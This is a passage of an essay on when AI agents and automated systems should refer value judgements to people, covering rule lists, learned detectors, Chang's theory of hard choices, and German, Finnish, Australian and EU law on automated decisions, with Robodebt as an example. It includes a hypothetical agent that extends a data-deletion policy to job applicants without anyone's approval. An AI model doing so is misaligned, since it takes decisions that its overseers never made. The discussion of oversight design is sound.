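Rules can miss a value judgement when it depends on a feature that almost never matters morally. Time zones, for example, seem purely technical, and most agents could set one without asking anybody. Servers often run on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and a nightly backup can start at midnight UTC without harming anyone. But if an agent sets midnight UTC as the deadline for a Californian housing benefit, applications will close at 4 p.m. in winter, before many people finish work, which makes it harder for employed people to apply. Someone listing morally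 sensitive features in advance would be unlikely to include time zones. Adding them afterwards would help with the next deadline, but it would also interrupt the agent whenever it schedules a backup.

Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (2022), recall a household example of the problem from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she told her three sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining-room table instead. A wider rule, such as "ask before you touch anything on the table", would have saved the flowers, but to write it she would have had to suspect that the table would be the source of trouble. The only rule that needed no such foresight was "ask before you do anything", and a mother preparing for guests could not have answered that many questions.

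Broad categories can still catch cases that nobody foresaw when writing them. Seo and Thorson also describe Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning computer reported missiles launched from the United States. His orders were to pass on any apparent launch at once, but he reported a malfunction instead, partly because the warning seemed to have passed 28 or 29 levels of checks too quickly. Whoever put an officer between the computer and the high command only had to know that a person should review launch warnings, and didn't need to predict that particular oddity. This arrangement would not have caught a fault in a part of the system that nobody considered dangerous.

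Particularists also have a reason not to take the point about open-endedness too far. If every feature were equally likely to matter, the colour of someone's shoelaces would be on a par with killing. Star reports that particularists try to avoid this result by saying that some features matter by default and others only in special circumstances. McKeever and Ridge criticise particularists' accounts of this difference, but almost everyone accepts that it exists. A list of the features that matter by default would catch many value-laden decisions. The decisions it missed would mostly be unusual ones, but some of those, such as the benefit deadline, affect a great many people.

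Whether a decision is a value judgement also depends on which aims people have already agreed on. A policy of deleting customer records after thirty days settles when to delete customers' records, but the agent has to notice that whether to treat rejected job applicants the same way is a separate question. If it matches the word "records" and sets the timer to thirty days for applicants too, it extends the policy without anybody's approval. The agent could make this mistake even if the list of moral features covered everything in the new case, because it could wrongly believe that people had already settled the matter.

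### Systems that learn from examples

Written lists have these problems because someone has to think of each entry. With machine learning, engineers can instead train a system to tell the difference using thousands of decisions that people have marked as value-laden or technical. If uncodifiability is a claim about rules, it might seem not to apply to a system with no stated rules.

A trained network is still a finite program. It turns each input into an output through a long series of fixed calculations, which one could in principle print out. If uncodifiability means that no finite procedure of any kind yields the right verdicts, then the network can't yield them either. But the same may be true of people. Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is itself a form of computation, and if it is, a finite procedure already produces whatever verdicts good people reach.

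McDowell denies only that we can write down principles from which someone could deduce the right verdicts. He allows that people's behaviour may have a physiological mechanism behind it. Read this way, uncodifiability doesn't apply to learned systems. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument even gives some reason for optimism, because if competent speakers have learned a pattern from examples, a machine with enough examples might learn it too.

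A more serious problem is that a finite set of training examples fits many different rules, as in Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who is taught to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. Suppose a company's past decisions about customers' health all came from its insurance team. A detector trained on those decisions may have learned to recognise either health data or the insurance team, since both fit every example. If it learned to recognise the insurance team, it would miss the same kind of decision when the travel department started asking customers about their medicines.

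Human pupils could go wrong in the same way, but McDowell thinks they mostly avoid this because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. They find the same things similar, funny or outrageous. Nobody can assume this about a machine. A language model may have acquired much of our sense of similarity from the enormous amount of human writing it has absorbed, but whether it has is an empirical question. The argument from uncodifiability can't show that such a model will fail to notice value questions, any more than it can show that a child will.

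Seo and Thorson think that more than similarity is missing. They distinguish being governed by rules, as a falling rock is, from following a rule, which people can do wrongly and others can correct. A diner who miscalculates a tip, for example, is following a rule but makes a mistake. On their view, moral rules belong to a community that keeps discussing and revising them, so learning them means continuing to take part in that discussion. In 2022 they judged that GPT-3, an early large language model, was governed by rules but did not follow any, because it had learned from a fixed body of text and could not deliberate with anyone about its usage.

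Developers now commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and users correct models in conversation every day, so the description of GPT-3 fits current systems less well. Whether these corrections make a model a member of a community is debatable. But a detector mainly needs to escalate the right decisions, and whether it is really following a rule matters less. Seo and Thorson admit that their distinction may make no difference for many AI systems.

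Their point about revision does matter in practice, because people's sense of what raises a moral question changes, while a detector keeps the sense it was trained on until someone retrains it. Software that identifies people in photographs, for example, once looked to many people like a convenience and later became the subject of privacy disputes. A detector trained on decisions from the earlier period would still classify it as technical.

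A learned detector also repeats the oversights of the people who labelled its examples. If none of them saw anything wrong with the benefit deadline, they will have labelled it a technical decision. The forum's members could at least see from their list of slurs that it would catch a post in which a woman quoted her harasser. They would have had to test a trained classifier on such a post to find that out.

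### A complete list and a fallible detector

Nobody can know that a list of warning signs is complete. As with the forum's list, only a person who looks at what got through can tell what it missed. To this extent, the argument against sorting decisions in advance is sound. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right that morality has a manageable set of principles, the argument holds until someone discovers them. It also holds for learned detectors, because their makers have to test them against somebody's judgement of which cases count.

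A detector that misses some value judgements can still be useful, and its owners can estimate how many it misses. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 decisions that an agent made without asking, and find no value judgements. If 1 per cent of all such decisions were value judgements, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a month without asking could still be making several hundred value judgements among them, and the estimate covers only those the reviewers can recognise.

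Sampling can also improve the rule. If a reviewer comes across the four o'clock deadline, the company can add public deadlines to the list or include the case when it next trains the detector. Aristotle expected a legal system to work in a similar way, with general laws covering most cases and someone correcting them where they fail. That correction requires a person to look at the case, so an organisation whose staff review only what the agent escalates can't make it for the cases the agent misses.

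## Hard choices as the cases to send to people

Many value judgements don't need human review. A coding agent that refuses to fund a new feature by selling customers' home addresses to burglars is making a value judgement, but nobody would want it to stop and ask. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes human review for a smaller set of cases, the hard choices. She expects machines to go on making choices for us, as banks' algorithms already do with mortgages, so she doesn't want to confine them to giving advice. Instead, she wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, and to bring people in at those points. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, quotes her conclusion that the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input".

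Chang uses "hard choice" narrowly, to mean a choice between two comparable options when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She says such options are on a par, and calls the relation parity. Usually each option is better in some respects, as with living in the city or the country.

### Two careers and $500

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options need not be equally good when neither is better. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) illustrates it with a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant, where only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Here $M$ is the musician's job, $A$ is the accountant's job, and $A^+$ is the same accounting job with an extra \$500 a year.

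1. Neither $M$ nor $A$ is better than the other.
2. $A^+$ is better than $A$.
3. $A^+$ is not better than $M$.
4. If $M$ and $A$ were equally good, anything better than $A$ would also be better than $M$.
5. So $M$ and $A$ are not equally good.

The third premise is the one to question. It is plausible because an extra $500 would hardly decide the choice for someone torn between music and accounting, whereas even one extra dollar should decide it if the two careers were exactly equal. A large enough improvement would decide it, such as Kozlovski's example of an accounting job that takes only ten hours a week.

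A program that gives each option a score can't reproduce this pattern. If $u$ is the score, then $u(M)=u(A)$ and $u(M)=u(A^+)$, because neither job in each pair is better than the other. But then $u(A^+)=u(A)$, although the job with the extra $500 is better. Weighted scoring of options, as in the Denver study, therefore always produces a winner or a tie.

The argument shows that "better", "worse" and "equally good" all fail to describe the two careers, but not that the careers are on a par, since they might not be comparable at all. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) argues for parity by looking at kinds of difference. Lemon sorbet differs greatly in tastiness from a saucer of mud, and the difference favours the sorbet. There is no difference between the sorbet and itself. The sorbet and a slice of apple pie do differ, but the difference favours neither. The two desserts are still comparable,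 because a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Chang thinks parity seems strange only if we assume that values work like weights.

Unlike equality, parity also doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. The better-paid accounting job is on a par with music, and music is on a par with the original accounting job, but the better-paid job is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) expect this to make parity a considerable extra challenge for robots. A robot can group equally good options and treat them as interchangeable, but it would be wrong to do the same with options on a par.

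### When a machine may toss a coin

Chang distinguishes parity from other situations in which neither option looks better, partly by asking whether one may settle the choice at random.

| Situation | What is true of the two careers | May one toss a coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | They are exactly as good as each other | Yes |
| Uncertainty | The chooser doesn't know which is better | Yes |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | Yes |
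| Vagueness | "Better career" is too imprecise to settle the matter | Yes |
| Parity | They are comparable and differ, but neither is better | No |

Chang says that choosing under uncertainty is like choosing between two black boxes. Incomparable options are beyond the reach of rational choice, so it is not irrational to pick one at random. If a concept is vague, one may make it precise however one likes. She is considering only how the options relate to each other, and allows that there may be outside reasons for tossing a coin, such as saving time. A machine could therefore settle all three kinds of choice by itself, but not a choice between options on a par.

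This is too permissive about uncertainty. A doctor who thinks one of two drugs is probably safer shouldn't toss a coin, and if a blood test would show which is safer, she should order it. The comparison with black boxes fits only when the evidence favours neither option and no more evidence is available.

A coin toss is ruled out under parity because, in Chang's view, a person can create a new reason to choose one of the options. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains her view that most reasons come from facts outside us, such as a job's salary. When those reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a new one by committing to something that one of the options offers. If a woman commits to a life of art, the artistic pleasure of the musician's job gives her a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. A coin toss would select a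 job without giving her such a reason. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary choices to detectives looking for the right answer, and people making hard choices to authors writing the next line of their lives.

People don't always commit. Someone can take the accounting job because the offer arrived first, which Chang calls drifting. Goodman warns that drifting can be terrible when the moral stakes are high, but both treat it as something people can do. If people may drift, it is unclear why they may not toss a coin. Wang thinks a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even though that choice can be hard in the relevant sense. Costella's *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024) also permits some kinds of arbitrary selection. If they are right, a choice's difficulty isn't enough to justify interrupting someone, and the machine also has to consider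 how much the choice matters to that person.

### Easy moral choices and hard choices about pudding

Hard choices and moral choices are different. Wang imagines a self-driving car that could arrive a little earlier by taking a 50 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian. Whether to take that risk is a moral choice, but an easy one. Choosing between pie and sorbet can be hard, but it isn't a moral choice. Every hard choice is value-laden in a broad sense, because it depends on what is good, but that good may be only the taste of a dessert.

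Hardness is also different from importance. Goodman points out that marrying the person you love is a big decision but may not be hard, while choosing between holidays in Italy and Ethiopia may be hard without being big. A choice can also be painful without being hard in this sense, and *Hard Choices* gives the example of cutting off your own arm to save your life. Schneier's "hard cases" could include all of these.

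Sending people only the hard choices should mean fewer interruptions, and it gives a better reason to ask a person. If one option is better, a sufficiently good machine might find it, and people would need some other reason to make the decision themselves. But no machine, however good, can find a better option when the options are on a par, because there isn't one.

But the proposal leaves every other value judgement with the machine, including those it gets wrong. Suppose blind customers are entitled to use the coding agent's new screen. Supporting screen readers is then better than not supporting them, so the choice isn't hard, and Chang's rule wouldn't send it to a person even if the agent chose wrongly. The machine must also decide that one option is better before it can conclude that a choice is easy, and that is often a value judgement. The decisions left to the machine therefore still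 involve values, and the proposal works only if people can already trust the machine with easy moral questions.

Chang is now trying to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project with simplified models. In its recruitment example, the software applies the employer's criteria, flags a hard choice between two candidates, and prompts the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer settles the case and changes the algorithm for later ones. The team is also making a prototype app, based on a language model, to help people with hard choices in their own lives. The page reports no results from the models or the app.

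### Vagueness and ignorance

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that cases like the two careers are cases of vagueness. Suppose the accountant's salary starts so low that music is clearly the better career, then rises one dollar at a time until accounting is clearly better. If the careers are on a par for some stretch in between, that stretch must end somewhere, and it's hard to believe that it ends at an exact dollar. So suppose that at some salary near the top of the stretch, it is indeterminate whether accounting is better or only on a par with music. At that salary it is false that music is better, but it isn't false that accounting is. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make accounting better, which contradicts the supposed indeterminacy. He concludes that the careers are never on a par, and that throughout the stretch it is indeterminate which is better.

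A defender of parity can reject the step that relies on the asymmetry, because ruling out music doesn't show that accounting is better if the two might be on a par. *Hard Choices* instead replies that if it were indeterminate what you should do, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, and then nothing about the choice itself would be hard. This will persuade only those who already agree that flipping a coin is wrong in such cases, and Wang thinks it is sometimes fine.

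If Broome is right, the argument against letting a machine choose at random becomes much weaker. There may still be a reason to ask a person, because most people would care who decided what "a better career" means for them, though few care exactly where a theme park sets its height limit.

Other philosophers think one of the careers is better and the chooser doesn't know which. On this view, she can't assume that the better-paid accounting job is no better than music. *Hard Choices* answers with cases in which the chooser is the authority on the facts. If you have tasted both desserts, nobody knows better than you which one tastes better to you now. You may find that neither does, and that adding a little whipped cream to the pie doesn't make it taste better than the other dessert. If you suspect the cream is too small an improvement to notice, you can add more, along with some cinnamon.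 The same could be true of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

Chang then extends the argument to choices where we have less authority. She says we need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence given what is at stake. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen light to carry on to work, but you would need to be surer that you hadn't left a baby in a parked car. She thinks you can likewise be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good.

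This extension is less convincing for careers than for desserts, because nobody can try each career for forty years. Chang accepts that we are probably ignorant in most hard choices, and denies only that ignorance is what makes them hard. This matters for her proposal because, if ignorance is the whole problem, a machine with records of thousands of similar people might be able to identify which career would be better for this woman, and it should tell her instead of waiting for her to commit.

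### Finding hard choices by machine

Even if parity exists, a machine has to detect it. Goodman argues that AI faces a hard limit here, because machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number, and no single number can represent options on a par. He concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. But as Kozlovski says, it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells us what to do in such cases. Goodman's argument shows that no objective function can represent a hard choice correctly, but whether a machine should choose anyway is a separate question. Kozlovski objects to letting it choose because we would lose the chance to shape our own lives.

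Goodman applies the argument to a popular plan for aligning AI, in which a machine learns what people value from their choices. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. A program that recognises only "better", "worse" and "equal" will infer that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet, and that she will always choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the desserts are on a par for her, neither inference is safe. Goodman also sees no obvious way to tell in advance when a hard choice will arise. This is a problem for Chang, who cites his work in support of her proposal, because her machine has to recognise hard choices when they arise.

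Wang examines more kinds of system and is also pessimistic about current ones. Some programs don't combine their objectives into one score. Instead, they list the Pareto optimal options, meaning those for which any alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. Such a list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. If a program gives two options equal probabilities, that might indicate a hard choice, uncertainty or a tie.

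Language models can say that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang doubts that anyone could reliably train them to recognise hard choices. A record that someone chose Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't show whether she preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it by thinking. Asking people to label their choices would help only if they could tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty, and he thinks this takes philosophical training. But the labels might not have to be so exact if they're only used to decide when to interrupt someone. A model that also flagged ties and uncertain cases would waste some of that person's time, but the extra flags wouldn't make it miss hard choices.

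Wang suggests building a detector from several scoring formulas with slightly different weights. If all the formulas give the same option the highest score, the machine ranks it first. If they all produce a tie, the options are equal. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. He doesn't test the design, but a small example shows how it would work. Suppose the musician's job scores 3 for security and 8 for art, and the accountant's scores 8 and 3. One formula gives security a weight of 0.45 and art 0.55, and the other reverses these weights. The first formula ranks the musician's job higher and the second ranks the accountant's higher, so the detector would classify the choice as hard.

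| Job | Total with security at 0.45 | Total with security at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Musician | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Accountant | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Accountant, small rise (security 8.2) | 5.34 | 5.86 |
| Accountant, large rise (security 10) | 6.15 | 6.85 |

The formulas rank the two original jobs differently and still do so after the small rise, though both treat the rise as an improvement. They give the same ranking only after the large rise. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and a single score can't produce it.

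But the result depends on the range of weights. If the engineers had used 0.495 and 0.505, the small rise would have made both formulas favour accounting. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices are hard. The calculation is also the same as for the insurer whose managers disagreed about the costs of error, although each manager might have thought that only one ratio was right. Wang says his range should represent weights that are all permissible, not uncertainty about a single correct weight. The program's output is the same in both cases, but Chang would allow a coin toss in only one of them.

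Even if an AI system could detect hard choices, it would not always be sensible to ask a person. Wang notes that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and that handing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause accidents. He recommends concentrating on decisions that are neither very frequent nor very fast.

### Whose commitment counts

The woman who commits to music is deciding about her own life, but a hiring committee that commits to valuing experience over potential affects the candidates. In Chang's recruitment example, it also affects later candidates it has never met. A rejected candidate could fairly object that she made no such commitment.

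One reply is that groups can make commitments too. Kozlovski asks whether "we, as a company" are committed to teamwork or to individual efficiency, and a company may be entitled to decide what kind of workplace it wants to be. Sometimes, though, the person affected can't commit at all. A post from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's view to medical decisions that others make for a child. It argues that deliberating and actively choosing acknowledge the values at stake in a way that leaving the matter to chance does not. This explains why the adults shouldn't toss a coin, but leaves open whether the parents' commitment or the doctors' should count when they differ.

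Goodman discusses a commitment that affects a great many people, the choice of what "fair" means in hiring software. He cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions. One requires the software to recommend men and women at equal rates. Another requires it to recommend qualified men and qualified women at equal rates, and to do the same for unqualified men and unqualified women. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants are qualified, but only 25 of 100 female applicants are. Software that recommends exactly the qualified people meets the second definition and fails the first. No software can meet both here unless it recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one, which an AI system can then apply.

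The conflict between the definitions doesn't show that they are on a par. People who disagree about fairness usually each think their own definition is better, and parity implies that they are all wrong. One definition may instead suit hiring and another lending, or one side may be right. Still, an employer has to use some definition, and someone will have to be accountable for that choice.

Dobbe and colleagues treat hard choices as political from the start. They apply Chang's idea, which she developed for a single chooser, to groups with different interests and unequal power. By "commitment" they mean a pledge developers make about how a system will operate, addressed to the people it affects. They argue that developers should identify hard choices and give the people affected ways to influence those choices, including by dissenting, but should not make the choices for them.

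Dobbe and colleagues expect hard choices at four stages: deciding what the system is for and who has a say, choosing what it can represent, choosing what it optimises, and putting it to use. Developers of hiring software, for example, have to decide whether to include data on gaps in an applicant's employment. With this data, the software may penalise someone who took time off to care for a parent, but without it, the software can't make allowances for that person. Dobbe and colleagues want the applicants and others affected to help decide this, and want developers to remain free not to build the system if dissent persists. They recognise that including more people makes it harder to reach a decision. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no trial of it.

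In some areas, people can make the hard choice once, as a matter of policy. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver may travel. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients a better chance of getting one, but adds transport time and risk to the organ. The researchers identified the rules that no other rule beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policy makers. Once they adopt a rule, a computer can rank the patients as soon as a liver arrives. Patients and their families can argue about the rule beforehand, and no doctor has to choose one patient over another while the organ deteriorates.

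## Laws that decide which decisions may be automated

Some countries have laws that set out in advance which official decisions a machine may make alone. Officials and courts then have to apply those laws to real cases.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance what counts as too fast. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard, because a police officer or a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable on that road in that weather. A rule is easier to predict and takes less work to apply, but sometimes a safe driver will be punished under it and a dangerous one will not. A standard can fit each case better if whoever applies it judges well.

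An official has discretion when a law lets them choose between lawful outcomes. If a council "may" waive a parking fine, it usually acts lawfully whether it waives the fine or collects it. If it must waive the fine whenever payment would cause "undue hardship", it has no discretion. It has to apply that standard, and a court can rule that it did so wrongly.

None of these categories matches the distinction between technical and value-laden decisions. Applying the speed limit is technical, because legislators have already traded safety against journey times. Deciding what counts as undue hardship is value-laden, even though the council has no discretion. An office may have complete discretion over the order in which it prints certificates, even when the choice involves no value judgement.

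### Germany: no discretion and no margin of assessment

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act, which is a binding official decision, entirely by machine. Another legal provision must permit this, and the decision must involve neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum* (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of assessment in judging whether the case meets them. An examiner marking an oral exam has such a margin, so a court will check that she followed the procedure but won't mark the exam again.

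*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration, gives only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions so far, namely vehicle registrations and broadcasting fee notices. The fee notice suits automation because the law fixes what each household owes, so the broadcaster mainly has to establish who lives where and whether they have paid. Germans still argue about whether people who own no television should pay, but the legislature has already settled that question, so issuing a notice doesn't require deciding it.

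Even this law has a less definite part, an exemption for cases of particular hardship. A student who lives on less than the welfare rate without drawing benefits might or might not qualify. A machine can calculate the amount due, but somebody has to interpret "hardship" to decide whether she owes it.

German tax law uses a looser test. The tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A return reaches an official in one of three ways:

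- the office's risk management software flags it as unusual;
- the office picks it for a random check;
- the taxpayer asks for a person, in a special section of the form.

This arrangement deals with a weakness of written escalation rules, which cover only the cases their authors foresaw. A woman who supports a disabled brother abroad may know that her case is unusual even if nothing on the form would show it. Random checks can find cases that both taxpayers and the software miss. The main drawback is that the software's criteria are confidential, so taxpayers can't dispute them as forum members could dispute a published list of slurs.

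The general Administrative Procedure Act has a similar safeguard. An authority that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated process would have missed. Unlike the tax code, the Act doesn't specify how the person can get an official to look at those facts.

The German states have their own procedure laws, which differ. Baden-Württemberg copied section 35a, while Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 left out its restrictions. Bavarian authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and offer people non-digital advice and hearings. Within the limits of European law, Bavaria may therefore allow a machine to make a discretionary decision that Baden-Württemberg would not.

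### Finland: consideration case by case

Finland chose a different test when it added section 53e to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Under the official Swedish text, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The second option lets an office split one decision, as the Denver study did. For example, an official could judge whether an applicant's illness excuses her late claim, and software could then calculate her payment.

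Finnish law requires the software to follow "processing rules", which are defined as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance, according to Finlex. A model that learned its own patterns from past decisions would not seem to qualify, however accurate it was. So people in Finland decide the matters that need individual consideration and write the rules for the rest.

Needing individual consideration is different from needing a value judgement. Someone may have to look closely at a handwritten receipt to tell whether it is genuine, but that is a question of fact. Ending a benefit on a child's eighteenth birthday needs no individual consideration, although the legislators who chose that age made a value judgement. The Finnish test would send the receipt to an official and let a machine end the benefit. This is sensible because the law has already set the age, but the test itself does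 not identify value judgements.

An office also has to determine which of its matters pass the test, and Finland makes that choice visible. According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, the Centre adopts a separate decision for each kind of matter it automates, setting out the grounds and the applicable laws. A matter that turns out not to meet the conditions goes to a person. Anyone who receives an automated decision must be told that it was automated and where to find the decision that introduced the system, so they can challenge the classification as well as the result.

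Finnish law allows for errors in the classification. A person can normally demand a free review of an automated decision, and the general Act doesn't allow a machine to decide the review. The right to a review isn't required when the automated decision grants everything a party asked for and affects no other party.

Since January 2024, customs law has allowed Finnish Customs to automatically grant some requests for review that contain a new claim or new evidence, but only an official may issue an adverse decision. A computer can check whether someone got what she asked for much more easily than whether a decision involved a value judgement. This test protects the applicant, but a mistaken refund also costs taxpayers, who don't get a review.

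### Australia: judgement and discretion

Australia's approach began as advice in 2004, when the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, published 27 principles on automating official decisions. The council thought systems that make decisions, rather than help an official make them, were generally suitable only for the parts of a decision that involve no discretion.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, gives the Council's reasons. Automating discretion could produce irrational outcomes or mishandle relevant and irrelevant considerations. It could also "fetter" the official's discretion, that is, bind someone whom the law expects to keep an open mind. Fettering would remain a danger even if the software usually produced good decisions, because the law entitles each applicant to have her own circumstances considered.

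The guide treats a wide range of wording as a sign of discretion. Some provisions obviously give discretion, because they say an official "may" do something or offer several options. The guide also includes provisions that require an official to be satisfied of something, or to apply a broad standard such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". According to the guide, the facts alone don't settle these decisions, because the official has to decide how much weight each fact deserves. This is close to the definition of a value-laden decision, although an official can also weigh conflicting evidence about a purely factual matter.

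Australian courts haven't settled whether a person must make every discretionary decision. The Ombudsman therefore advises agencies to get independent legal advice on whether such a decision needs an official before they automate it.

### An undefined term and a choice with one lawful outcome

Suppose a law requires an office to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Under the Australian guide, this would count as discretion, since its examples include judgements about the public interest. German lawyers classify the phrase as an indeterminate legal concept. A German court can fully review the office's interpretation, so in law there is one correct answer and the office has no discretion.

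The wording of Germany's section 35a would therefore let a machine decide the permit if another provision allowed it, even though weighing a public interest against a private one is plainly a value judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that terms that require such judgements exceed what algorithms can handle. They would like section 35a to exclude these terms from automation, but find that its history doesn't support that reading.

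The German test mainly tracks whether the authority or a court makes the final decision. This matters because when an authority has discretion, a judge can't simply replace a poor choice with a better one, so a machine's poor choice might stand. But the test will still allow some value judgements to be automated. The other condition in section 35a provides some protection, because the legislature has to permit each use of full automation and can refuse when a law contains terms like "public interest".

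Conversely, a law may grant discretion when the facts leave only one lawful outcome. Suppose a council "may" order the demolition of dangerous walls, and one is about to fall on a nursery's playground. Any decision other than demolition might be unlawful, and German lawyers would say that the council's discretion has been reduced to zero. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that automated decisions may be lawful in such cases.

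Recognising that a case has only one acceptable decision is difficult. Somebody has to consider whether the council could prop up the wall, fence it off or close the playground for a week, and whether those measures would protect the children well enough. A machine that concludes that only demolition is acceptable has already done most of the weighing that the law reserved for an official. A rule that refers a case to an official whenever the statute contains the word "may" would avoid this, but it would also refer some cases in which the wall obviously has to come down.

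Internal guidelines produce another borderline case. If a ministry tells its offices to waive every fee below ten euros, officials still have discretion under the statute but little in practice. A program can easily apply the guideline, but it can less easily detect an unusual applicant for whom the guideline was never meant. In Australia, an official who ignored the possibility of such an applicant would be fettering her discretion.

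Misclassifying a decision has legal consequences. German scholars tend to think that a fully automated decision made without the required permission is unlawful but still valid, and a court may disregard the error. If the decision also required discretion, the error is more serious and can make the decision void. The recipient may not learn which kind of decision it was until she goes to court.

### European laws that sort by effect or by task

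The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sorts decisions by their effects on people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

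Under this test, refusing someone a loan counts as serious whether the decision follows a fixed formula or calls for delicate judgement. A charity's choice of which cause to put first on its website falls outside Article 22, however value-laden it is. Sorting decisions by their effect avoids the dispute about facts and values, and an outsider can often see how much a decision matters to someone without knowing how it was made.

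Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it was unclear whether this included credit scores. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use them when deciding on loans. SCHUFA could say that it only supplied a number, and a bank could say that its own staff made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank's refusal depends heavily on it.

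The ruling closed a loophole that would have let a lender escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "refuse". But it also made it harder to tell when a score counts as an automated decision. Suppose one bank turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads their accounts and turns down 60. The same score could be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second, and SCHUFA could not tell which by examining its own software. Even the first bank's refusal rate doesn't prove that the score decided the outcome, because staff may have studied every file and reached the same result independently. A commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer objects that the Court replaced an objective test, whether a person took part, with a question of influence that is hard to prove.

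The same problem affects section 35a, which restricts only full automation. German law does little to restrict software that recommends a decision to an official. An authority that is barred from fully automating a discretionary decision can therefore buy a program that recommends one, and its staff may gradually stop exercising their discretion. Whether staff in that position correct the program's errors is an empirical question.

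From December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of "substantially automated" decisions that significantly affect people. This broader wording should include some decisions in which a person plays a minor part. However, the law only requires disclosure and doesn't guarantee that an official will look at the case.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also looks at the task the software performs. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including several in employment, credit and public benefits, and requires human oversight for them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of a few limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. Systems that profile people never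 qualify. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply, so nobody can say how well the exemption works.

Classifying a task as procedural will probably work well for software that puts scanned letters into the right folders. But suppose a benefits office uses a program to separate complete applications from incomplete ones, and the incomplete ones wait an extra six weeks. Checking for missing pages sounds procedural, yet people who struggle with official language will wait longest, and some of them may miss a rent payment. The classification then depends on whether the delay counts as a material influence on the outcome. As with SCHUFA's scores, that depends on how the office uses the program's output, which the name of the task does not reliably show.

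### Robodebt and Colorado's benefits system

Two well-known failures happened in work that looked like calculation. Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for the whole year. Where nothing better was available, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

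A simplified example shows the effect. A man earns \$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit of \$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above \$100. He earned nothing while claiming, so he was entitled to all of it. His income for the year was \$26,000, which averages \$1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be only

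$$500 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 50.$$

The software calculates that the government overpaid a man by \$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills him \$5,850, although he owes nothing.

The arithmetic was correct, but the government treated an average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which Australian law did not allow. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least \$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about \$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

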